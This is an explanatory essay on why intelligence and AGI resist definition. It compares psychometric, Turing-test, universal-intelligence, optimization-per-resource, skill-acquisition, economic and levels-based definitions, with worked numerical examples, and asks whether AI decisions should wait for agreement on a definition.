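# The disputed definition of intelligence, and whether decisions about AI should wait for it

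## The dispute over what intelligence is, and the decisions said to depend on it

Intelligence is the ordinary name for whatever lets a person or an animal learn, reason and cope with new situations. Psychologists have tried for more than a century to define it more exactly, but they have not agreed on a definition. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first useful intelligence test in France in 1905. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, call this somewhat premature because researchers had until then given the concept little scientific attention. Much of the later argument about what intelligence is has therefore been about what the tests were measuring.

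In the mid-1950s, a group of researchers named a new field artificial intelligence (AI), and the disagreement over what intelligence means carried over to it. That disagreement now matters outside psychology, because legislators write rules for AI systems, companies sign agreements that depend on the arrival of human-level AI, and hospitals and employers decide which systems to use. This has led to a second dispute, over whether any of these decisions can be sound while the definition remains unsettled.

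### Three questions that share a word

People who argue about "intelligence" in machines may be arguing about what intelligence is, what counts as AI, or what counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks.

The question about intelligence concerns a property that people have and that most would say some animals have. Researchers argue about whether groups, machines and hypothetical aliens have it too. The question about AI is where to draw the boundary of a field and its products, and a convention can settle that without a theory of intelligence. Suppose a tax office runs a program that flags odd returns using rules its staff wrote by hand. Nobody thinks the program is intelligent, but the drafters of a statute on AI still have to decide whether the statute covers it. The question about AGI is where to set a threshold,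 and authors who use the term set it in different places.

Specialists also conflate defining intelligence with defining AI. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, set out to define the field in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). William Rapaport objected in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2020) that Wang had defined only intelligence, not AI.

### What psychologists answered

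In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published the views of fourteen leading investigators on the nature and measurement of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, reprints several of their answers. Lewis Terman of Stanford equated intelligence with "the ability to carry on abstract thinking". H. Woodrow defined it as "the capacity to acquire capacity". S. S. Colvin called a person intelligent insofar as he had learned, or could learn, to adjust to his environment, and N. E. Haggerty gave a list running from sensation through memory to reasoning. Some contributors kept to knowledge and cognition, while others, as Urbina and Dillon note, included qualities such as perseverance.

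E. L. Thorndike, of Columbia University, thought harder about the question itself than the other contributors did. He guessed that people sorting human behaviour by whether it mainly involved intellect, character, skill or temperament would agree in perhaps ninety per cent of cases, but might "agree very seldom" if they tried to make the division absolute. He had no data for the figure, though people commonly agree about clear cases and disagree about borderline ones. He concluded that "definitions and distinctions are pragmatic", and adopted a definition of intellect as "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". He thought this was more than one power, pointing out that the child who is best of a thousand at mental multiplication will not be the best at verbal puzzles.

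Sixty-five years later, Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman collected the opinions of twenty-four experts, along with a framework of fifty-five categories for classifying them. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998) compare the two rounds in *Human Abilities* and find that learning and adaptation to the environment remained important. The new emphasis in 1986 was metacognition, the ability to understand and control oneself. Urbina and Dillon think the definitions in the same surveys became more sophisticated, but that the experts' views may have moved further apart: some contributors looked to the nervous system, some to motivation, some to the demands of the surrounding culture, and Anne Anastasi located intelligence in behaviour rather than in the individual.

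Both readings can be right because the shared element is so broad. *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence* treats adaptation as the agreed purpose of intelligence and suggests that abstract thought, judgement and learning all serve it. Terman, whose answer follows Thorndike's in the journal, had already reported Meumann's objection to this kind of definition. Stern had defined intelligence as "general adaptability to the new problems and conditions of life", and Meumann replied that this does not indicate the value of different kinds of adaptation. A colony of bacteria that becomes resistant to an antibiotic has adapted to its environment, but few psychologists would call it intelligent. The definition therefore needs to specify which adaptations count, and the experts disagree about that.

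Still, experts disagree less than the number of answers suggests. According to *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, one definition has found widespread, though not unanimous, agreement among experts since the mid-1990s. It comes from a statement signed by fifty-two experts and describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas and learning from experience. The signatures don't show how many experts would have refused to sign, and the words "among other things" leave the list of abilities open. Even so, the definition is closer to a consensus than anything the surveys produced.

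That consensus belongs mainly to Western psychology. Sternberg and Kaufman cite studies from elsewhere, which report that the word for intelligence in Zimbabwe, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, particularly in social relationships, and that Chewa adults in Zambia count cooperativeness and obedience as part of intelligence. Views also differed within San Jose, California, where a study of parents from several ethnic groups found that Latino parents tended to stress social competence, while Anglo and Asian parents tended to stress cognitive skill, as teachers did. The groups ranked in school performance exactly as they ranked in how closely the parents' conception of intelligence matched the teachers'. A handful of groups is too few to establish a cause, but Sternberg and Kaufman attribute the match to teachers rewarding children who had grown up with the teachers' own idea of intelligence.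 If they are right, an unwritten definition was already shaping decisions about pupils.

### Seventy-one definitions

Legg and Hutter drew on a wider range of sources than either survey, collecting eighteen definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, thirty-five from psychologists and eighteen from AI researchers. They thought the usual pessimism about defining intelligence was overdone, since many of the definitions, suitably interpreted, express the same idea in different words. On their reading, intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with an environment. It is related to the agent's success at some goal and depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. From this they built their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They have also expressed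 it mathematically.

That synthesis leans towards the definitions from AI, Legg and Hutter's own field. The word "goal" or "goals" appears in nine of the collection's eighteen entries from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter's own, but in only two of the thirty-five from psychologists. Legg and Hutter concede that it is hard to argue for any definition as objectively the correct one, but they claim that some are more concise, precise and general than others.

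Definitions of intelligence also differ in substance, not only in wording. Arthur Jensen called intelligence a general factor that runs through all types of performance, while Anastasi denied that it is a single ability. Cyril Burt wanted emotional and moral qualities kept separate from it, but Stoddard's definition includes social value and a resistance to emotional forces. Calling something intelligent also praises it, so intelligence may be what philosophers call an essentially contested concept, one whose competent users keep disagreeing about how to apply it.

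An old disagreement over whether knowledge is part of intelligence matters especially for AI. In 1921, V. A. C. Henmon counted both the capacity for knowledge and "knowledge possessed", while Woodrow counted only the capacity. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, hold an enormous amount of knowledge taken from text, so they fare better under Henmon's definition, while Woodrow's leaves open whether they are intelligent. *Defining Intelligence*, an article on the gap between human and artificial intelligence, takes a position close to Woodrow's and concludes that the evidence better supports "artificial achievement and expertise".

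### Dictionary, working and operational definitions

People disagree partly because they offer different kinds of definition. A dictionary definition describes how people already use a word, so a survey of speakers could show that the *American Heritage Dictionary* is wrong to define intelligence as "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge". Wang thinks the dictionary definition of AI is easy to give, since it is what AI researchers have been doing. That definition is good enough for a journal reviewer deciding whether a submission is in scope, but it would lead to chaos as a research goal, because those researchers have pursued theorem proving, expert systems, neural networks and much else.

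A working definition stipulates how a word will be used for some purpose. Whoever adopts it can revise it and does not claim that it captures what the word really means. Wang's working definition of intelligence is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". In his sense, a system has sufficient knowledge when it knows the proper procedure for solving a problem, and sufficient resources when it has the time and memory to carry the procedure out. A system needs intelligence when it lacks either. A conventional sorting program has both, so it falls outside the definition.

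An operational definition defines a term by the procedure used to measure it. The standard example is the psychologist Edwin Boring's claim, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), that intelligence is what the tests test. Sternberg and Kaufman call this empty and circular, and Terman had already warned in *Intelligence and Its Measurement* (1921) against defining intelligence solely by the ability to pass the tests of a given scale. The criticism is a little hard on Boring, who was summarizing real regularities. The differences among people's scores on one test are roughly the same on another, and an adult's score changes little over the years, so the tests were evidently measuring something. Whether they measure what people ordinarily mean by intelligence is a separate question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure.

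For judging working definitions Wang borrows four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who drew them up in 1950 for the concept of probability:

- *Similarity* is closeness to common usage. A definition of intelligence that did not fit a normal human being would be about something else, and one that required human biology or history would rule out animal and machine intelligence in advance. It should not let in every program that does arithmetic either.
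- *Exactness* means that the definition draws a sharp line, or gives guidance on degrees. Wang therefore bars definitions that lean on "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" unless someone defines those first.
- *Fruitfulness* is what distinguishes a working definition from a dictionary one. For an AI researcher, the definition has to indicate what to build and which features of human intelligence to leave out.
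- *Simplicity* Wang treats as economy, on the ground that a simpler concept is easier to use.

The criteria can conflict. Boring's definition is simple and fairly exact, but it gives a designer almost no help. Wang admits that researchers choose the weights subjectively, so two careful people could apply all four criteria and reach different definitions. Fruitfulness also depends on what the definition is for. Wang, as a researcher, wants one that guides construction. A regulator wants one that separates systems that need rules from those that don't, and a hospital buying software may want neither. Carnap's criteria give no reason to expect one definition to suit all of them.

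### What people now mean by AGI

Nearly all definitions of AGI are working definitions, written for very different purposes. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that tests AI systems, collects several. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published in *Scientific American* in September 2026, adds others.

| Whose definition | The phrase | What one would have to check |
|---|---|---|
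| OpenAI's charter of 2018, quoted by METR | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Performance against people across the economy |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, by a press report that METR cites | "generating $100 billion in profits" | A company's accounts |
| Satya Nadella, head of Microsoft, as METR summarises him | "10% world GDP growth rates" | National statistics |
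| METR, for its own use | "automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level" | Performance on expert work, including projects that last months |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, quoted by Musser | "We got AGI when we started to have language" | What the early language models could do |

By the last of these, AGI arrived years ago. Agüera y Arcas argues this because the first large language models, though barely articulate, could take on tasks for which nobody had directly trained them. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions; a pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. He complains that many people who say "AGI" today mean superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks. A 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, which METR summarises, sets out five levels of AGI, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", instead of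 a single threshold, and puts systems such as ChatGPT on the lowest.

Other researchers look at how a system gets its abilities. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet, and should learn better than people do from far less reading. Profit does not measure how efficiently a system learns, because a firm could earn $100 billion from software that learns very wastefully, and a system that met Bach's standard might never earn anything.

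OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026 and said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI in the 1990s, used the model and found that it was faster than him but did only things he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. He and OpenAI could agree about everything Astra did and still disagree about how close it is to AGI, because they could be using different definitions.

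### The two claims

The first claim to be tested is that people should put off strategic decisions about AI until they agree on what intelligence is. SciPod's summary of Wang's paper for general readers says that to meet the challenges of AI successfully, "we need to be able to clearly define" the term. The reasoning is that a government can't forecast AI or say which kinds are desirable if it can't say what it is regulating. Wang shares this worry about policy, but he doesn't go as far as the claim. He writes that research cannot be suspended until the community accepts a definition, since physics, chemistry and biology also acquired their boundaries gradually.

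The second claim is that the lack of a definition is a reason to act now. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, has defended a weaker claim. In reply to the objection that AGI is too ill-defined to discuss, it argued that people often do useful work on things before they have precise definitions, and gave numbers and self-driving cars as examples. This implies that people can act without a definition, but not that the lack of one is a reason to act. The stronger claim needs a further premise, that after a century without agreement nobody should expect it before the next systems are in use, so waiting for a definition means accepting whatever happens in the meantime. The first and second claims could both be false, since for a given decision the missing definition may be a reason neither to wait nor to hurry.

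## Comparing the main definitions of intelligence

Most working definitions of intelligence in machines fall into one of seven kinds. They differ first in what they count as an achievement.

| Definition | What counts as an achievement | How one measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's test | Passing for a person in conversation | Judges' guesses |
| Psychometric | Doing well on the range of abilities that tests find in people | Human test batteries, adapted |
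| Universal intelligence | Collecting reward in many environments | A weighted sum that nobody can compute exactly |
| Optimization per resource | Reaching rare and preferred outcomes cheaply | Bits, divided by time, energy or computation |
| Skill acquisition | Learning new tasks from little experience | Unfamiliar puzzles and games |
| Economic | Doing paid work, or producing income | Trials of work, accounts, national statistics |
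| Levels of AGI | Matching a given share of skilled adults on many tasks | Percentiles |

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a program that consists only of a gigantic look-up table, with a sensible reply stored for every turn a conversation could take. The program is highly intelligent by some of these definitions and barely intelligent by others.

### Turing's conversation test

Alan Turing thought the question whether machines can think was too vague to be worth discussing, and in 1950 he put a game in its place. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and with a machine, then has to say which is which. The machine does well if judges can't reliably tell. Conversation is a broader test than it sounds, because a judge can ask for a poem, a sum or a chess move. Turing called question and answer "suitable for introducing almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", in a passage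 quoted by IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*

For decades most people considered the Turing test nearly impossible to pass. In a 2025 study reported by IEEE Spectrum, judges talked for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and they picked the AI as the human 73 per cent of the time. Judges who could not tell the two apart would have picked it about half the time, so the AI seemed more human than the people did. Seeming human is a real skill but a rather different one from intelligence, and leading models of the same period often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry".

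Critics have long complained that the game tests humanness. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that a machine has to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic to pass. They also describe judges who took a real person for a machine because, as one judge explained, no human would know that much about Shakespeare. Turing had partly conceded the point. He accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and so fail his game, which makes failure weak evidence that a machine can't think. His only reply was that nobody need worry about this if a machine passes.

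Block's machine is the more serious problem, because it would pass. Its answers would all be sensible, yet most people would say that the intelligence belonged to whoever filled in the table. One reply is that nobody could build it. A table with an entry for every 500-character message in a 27-symbol alphabet would need about 10^715 entries, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Any machine that passes must therefore do something cleverer than look up answers. Legg and Hutter also need a reply, because their definition considers only behaviour. They do not care whether a machine uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it performs well across a huge range of problems. They respond similarly to John Searle's Chinese room argument, which holds that a system could give all the right answers without understanding any of them. In their view, understanding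 matters only so far as it affects performance.

### Psychometrics, from Spearman to an AGI score

Psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities, begins with a pattern in people's scores. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects seemed to have little in common. He inferred that a general factor, *g*, contributes to every mental task alongside abilities specific to each. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) notes that later studies have repeatedly found the pattern. Its cause is less certain. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations would appear without a general factor if each test drew on a random sample of many small, independent abilities.

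The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which most major individually administered intelligence tests now follow, keeps *g* but places it at the top of a hierarchy. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the psychologist Kevin McGrew's three-level synthesis, which has sixteen broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and auditory processing, below *g* and more than eighty narrow abilities below those.

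*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which McGrew co-wrote, turns this model into a threshold for machines. It defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It leaves out six of McGrew's physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, and groups the rest into ten abilities, each worth ten points. IQ ranks a person against a population, and Legg and Hutter had objected that such a ranking would make little sense for machines, because the population changes with every new release. Using a well-educated adult as a fixed standard avoids this problem.

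| Ability | Examples of the tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating text, sound and images | 2 | 4 |
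| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new facts, stories and procedures | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting, comparing | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework shows only these two models, and web searches in October 2026 found no score for a 2026 model, so the 57 per cent applies to a 2025 system.

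The profile of scores is more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues think users overlook this memory failing because developers work around it. For example, a model can keep an entire codebase in its context window, the text it can process at once, which looks like memory until the task lasts for weeks. They call such workarounds "capability contortions". The same number of missing points can also be harder to gain in one ability than in another. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts the possible advances into routine engineering, breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models, and changes as large as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

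#### Why the kind of average matters

If a system scores 100 per cent on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, the arithmetic mean of its scores is 90 per cent, which sounds nearly human. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so the single zero makes it 0. A geometric mean mostly prevents strength in one ability from making up for weakness in another, as it can in an arithmetic mean.

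Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system should count as generally intelligent if it can't retain new information between sessions, however high its other scores. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They warn that a system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the individual scores along with the total. They also say that their equal weights are one choice among many.

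Fourati goes further and replaces the arithmetic mean with a family of averages, in which a parameter, *p*, controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The average is arithmetic when *p* is 1, geometric when it is 0, and harmonic, the strictest of the three, when it is −1. He then averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 per cent to 7, and GPT-5's from 58 (its total in an earlier version of the scores) to 24. Fourati cites as support GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles. That support is weak because the share of puzzles solved and an average over *p* have no common unit.

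The geometric mean is 0 if any score is 0, so GPT-5, which scores 0 on memory storage, strictly gets 0 overall. Fourati reports 16 per cent only because he replaces that zero with a millionth. With a trillionth instead, the result would fall to about 4 per cent. The result also depends on how the abilities are divided. McGrew's list has a single ability called long-term storage and retrieval, which later versions of the CHC model split in two. Merging the two again leaves nine abilities, and GPT-5 scores 20 per cent on the combined one. This raises its geometric mean from 0 to about 54 per cent, but its arithmetic mean only from 57 to 61 per cent.

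#### Human tests on things that are not human

A deeper objection is that human intelligence tests may lack construct validity for programs. An examiner can infer something about a person's reasoning from a vocabulary test because the two abilities are correlated in people, but nobody can assume the same correlation in a program. Legg and Hutter imagine a computer with only special routines for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies. It might get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless at anything else.

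Hendrycks and colleagues have two defences. They test far more than an IQ battery does, so a few special routines would not be enough to score well. They also define tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and tell evaluators to rephrase questions or use new ones, in case a company has trained its model on the published ones. This is a good answer to cheating but a weaker one to narrowness, because the framework checks coverage of ten areas. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that breadth across areas is not the same as coping with conditions unlike any seen before. The same paper points out that the definition leaves open whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it at every step, which would matter to a company replacing staff.

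### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would not depend on human abilities at all. Their verbal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, has this formula behind it:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** (pi) is the agent. It can be any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. A person pressing buttons would do.
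- **μ** (mu) is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probabilities of what the agent observes next and how much reward it gets.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(μ, π)** is the agent's score in one environment, meaning the total reward it can expect to collect there.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen *reference machine*, which one can think of as a programming language.
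- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight on that score. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- **Σ** means "add up", and **Υ** (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

One of their example environments is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if it is right. Always guessing one head is the best policy if the coins are fair, but it may not be if they are biased, and a good agent will eventually notice this and change its guess. The reward defines the agent's goal, much as a trainer gets a dog to do a trick by giving it treats.

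There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all carry equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter take this expectation to be part of what people mean by intelligence.

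The measure gives sensible results for simple cases. IBM's Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, and a crude program that records which actions have paid off scores higher. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gets the highest score. It weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience. No computer could run AIXI, and none could calculate Υ exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a sample of randomly generated environments, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) tries to make a practical test. Nobody knows how humans would score. Legg and Hutter think humans might not do especially well against some learning algorithms, because human brains are specialised for human senses.

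#### How the reference machine can decide the winner

In a hypothetical case with only three environments, agent A is excellent in the first and poor in the other two, while agent B is mediocre in the first and excellent in the other two.

| Environment | A's score | B's score | Bits on machine 1 | Weight | Bits on machine 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
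| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 1/16 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 | 1/32 | 5 | 1/32 |

On machine 1, A scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.253 and B scores 0.5/4 + 0.9/8 + 0.9/32 ≈ 0.266, so B leads. On machine 2, the first environment is one bit shorter and the second is one bit longer. With the same behavior from both agents, A now scores 0.466 and B scores 0.334, so A leads.

Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could change how agents rank. A theorem limits this effect somewhat by showing that switching machines changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. That difference hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a very long string, but it can matter a lot when ranking agents, because each bit halves or doubles a weight. In the example, a single bit was enough to change the ranking.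 Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as everyone used simple machines.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for some choices of reference machine, AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, scores close to zero while other agents score close to 1. To prove this, they take the first action AIXI would take and construct an environment in which that action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all of the weight.

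Conversely, for any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which that policy scores almost the maximum. This machine gives most of the weight to an environment that permanently punishes any departure from the policy.

Those machines are obviously rigged, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. Markus Müller tried to find one by letting universal machines simulate each other and looking for a stable ranking among them. He found that no stable ranking exists. One could instead accept only machines that need just a short program to imitate some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. The formula still gives a definite order for researchers who agree on a machine, but it can't settle an argument between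 people who would choose different ones.

Other critics reject the preference for simplicity itself. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but objects to using Occam's razor to weight them. The defence is that infinitely many environments require some weighting, which is true but doesn't show that this weighting is right.

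### Yudkowsky: optimization divided by resources

Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, took the opposite view in two 2008 essays, *Measuring Optimization Power* and *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. He proposed measuring how strongly a system steers the world towards what it prefers, then dividing by the resources it used.

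The first part works like this. List all the possible outcomes and rank them by the system's own preferences. Count the share that are at least as good as the outcome it got. The optimization power, in bits, is the number of times one would have to halve the full set to get down to that share:

optimization power = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

Suppose one scheduling program finds a timetable among the best 1 in 1,024 (10 bits), and a second finds one among the best 1 in 1,048,576 (20 bits). If the first took one hour and the second four, the first scores 10 bits per hour and the second 5, so the first counts as more intelligent even though its timetable is worse.

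This explains why Yudkowsky, like many people, can grant evolution's achievements and still call it stupid. Natural selection has produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, but it took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of dead organisms. Block's machine is also inefficient, because its table would need more material than the universe contains. The term "cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, which only plays chess, by requiring a system to be efficient over many kinds of problem.

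Because this definition divides by the resources used, rankings can depend on which resources one counts. If the first program used 10 kilowatt-hours and the second used 5, the first achieves 1 bit per kilowatt-hour and the second 4, which reverses their order. There is also no obvious place to stop counting. The resources behind a chatbot's answer could include the electricity for that answer, the training of the model, or the centuries of human writing used in the training. Those behind a person's answer could include their childhood and arguably all of evolution. The number of bits also depends on how finely one divides the possible outcomes. A defender can reply that large gaps, such as the one between evolution and an engineer, remain under any sensible unit. But those comparisons were not in dispute, and most of the disputed ones, such as a language model against a lawyer, depend on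 what one counts.

### Chollet: how quickly a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from anything it had met. On this view, skill is a product of intelligence but does not measure it, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill at a given game with enough practice data or hand-written rules. If two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 40 moves and the other after 4,000, they are equally skilled, but Chollet would call the first more intelligent. Block's machine never acquires a skill, because all its skills were built in.

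He built a test to go with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each of the original puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count, so that being well read gives a person little advantage.

A single puzzle of this kind shows whether the solver found the rule, but not how much experience it would have needed to learn a longer skill. The 2026 version, ARC-AGI-3, therefore uses small interactive games without instructions and scores a system on how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes this from cost efficiency, which concerns computing and is what most benchmarks measure. A system could use an enormous amount of computing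 between moves and still score well if it made few of them, though this would lower its score on Yudkowsky's quotient.

The test is narrower than the definition. Chollet's definition takes account of everything a system knew and practised beforehand, while the test counts only actions taken after the game starts. A model that has trained on thousands of similar games may need very few moves in a new one. GPT-6 Astra used fewer than the human baseline, and the count alone doesn't show how much of that came from earlier training. ARC Prize partly addresses this by keeping its test games private, so a model can't have practised on those exact ones, and human players also bring years of experience to a new game. But nobody has a common unit for a human childhood and a training run, so the prior-knowledge part of Chollet's definition remains largely unmeasured. His formula for it relies on the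 lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can compute exactly, for the same reason that nobody can compute Υ.

### Economic definitions and DeepMind's levels

An economist might care only whether a system can do the work, since that is what matters for wages and growth, and not whether it learned quickly or resembles a person. Economic definitions of AGI are based on either the work itself, as in OpenAI's charter, or the money that follows from it, as in the reported agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI on $100 billion in profits.

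Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies also make billions. The iPhone did, and it isn't generally intelligent. This objection refutes a profit threshold as a definition of intelligence. It is much weaker against the charter's definition, since an iPhone does not outperform people at most economically valuable work. The problem with the charter's definition is that the work worth paying for changes. When a machine makes a task cheap, that task's share of the economy may shrink, and "most economically valuable work" then refers to different jobs, which the machine perhaps can't do.

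Hendrycks and colleagues prefer a separate name, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They expect that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and AI that can attack a power grid. A low AGI score would therefore not rule out either kind.

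In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to avoid depending on the market. They judge a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, because a law or public outcry might keep a capable system out of use. Like Agüera y Arcas, they grade performance and generality separately. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system is better than everyone. Each level has a narrow version and a general version, and the general version requires performing at that level on most cognitive tasks.

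A system's general level depends heavily on what counts as "most" tasks. Suppose a system outperforms 99 per cent of skilled adults on sixty of a hundred tasks, but only 20 per cent of them on the other forty. It reaches the second-highest general level if "most" means a simple majority, but is not even Competent if it means nine tasks in ten. Adding thirty tasks of the kind it does badly would also lower its level, because sixty is less than half of 130. Morris and colleagues do not supply a final list of tasks, and believe any benchmark should keep growing as people think of new ones. Their framework therefore provides useful terms, such as "expert but narrow", but does not yet give two evaluators a way to arrive at the same level.

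### The case against a single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think the search for the right scale is a mistake. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's verbal definition. On their view, intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments, but nobody can turn it into one number without arbitrary choices. If somebody lists all the types of task, gives each a weight, and works out that a system has an intelligence of 3.56 on Model X, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

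The definitions above support these claims. A one-bit change on the reference machine reversed the order of two agents, changing the unit of resources reversed the order of two scheduling programs, and combining two kinds of memory into one raised GPT-5's geometric mean from 0 to 54 per cent.

In their view, people are not a useful yardstick for intelligence. People are good at learning languages but poor at abstract logic and slow at arithmetic, so a test built around human strengths makes human intelligence look general. People would quickly fail in most environments, such as the deep sea or midair. A dolphin that judged people by how well they manage in the ocean would make the same mistake as a person who called a self-driving car stupid because it cannot play chess.

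Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose the terms familiar and strange intelligence instead. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles one's own. To humans, a dog's is more familiar than an octopus's, and an AI's is the strangest yet. The idea builds on Susan Schneider's account of "savant systems", which are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. One should expect a strange intelligence to make mistakes that no person would make. For example, researchers can make an image classifier label a picture absurdly by altering it in ways people don't notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, though many critics had taken the errors as proof that the classifiers understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which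 people don't treat as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

The argument applies to enthusiasts as well as sceptics. A single ridiculous failure doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and a high IQ score doesn't show that it has the abilities that usually go with a high IQ in people.

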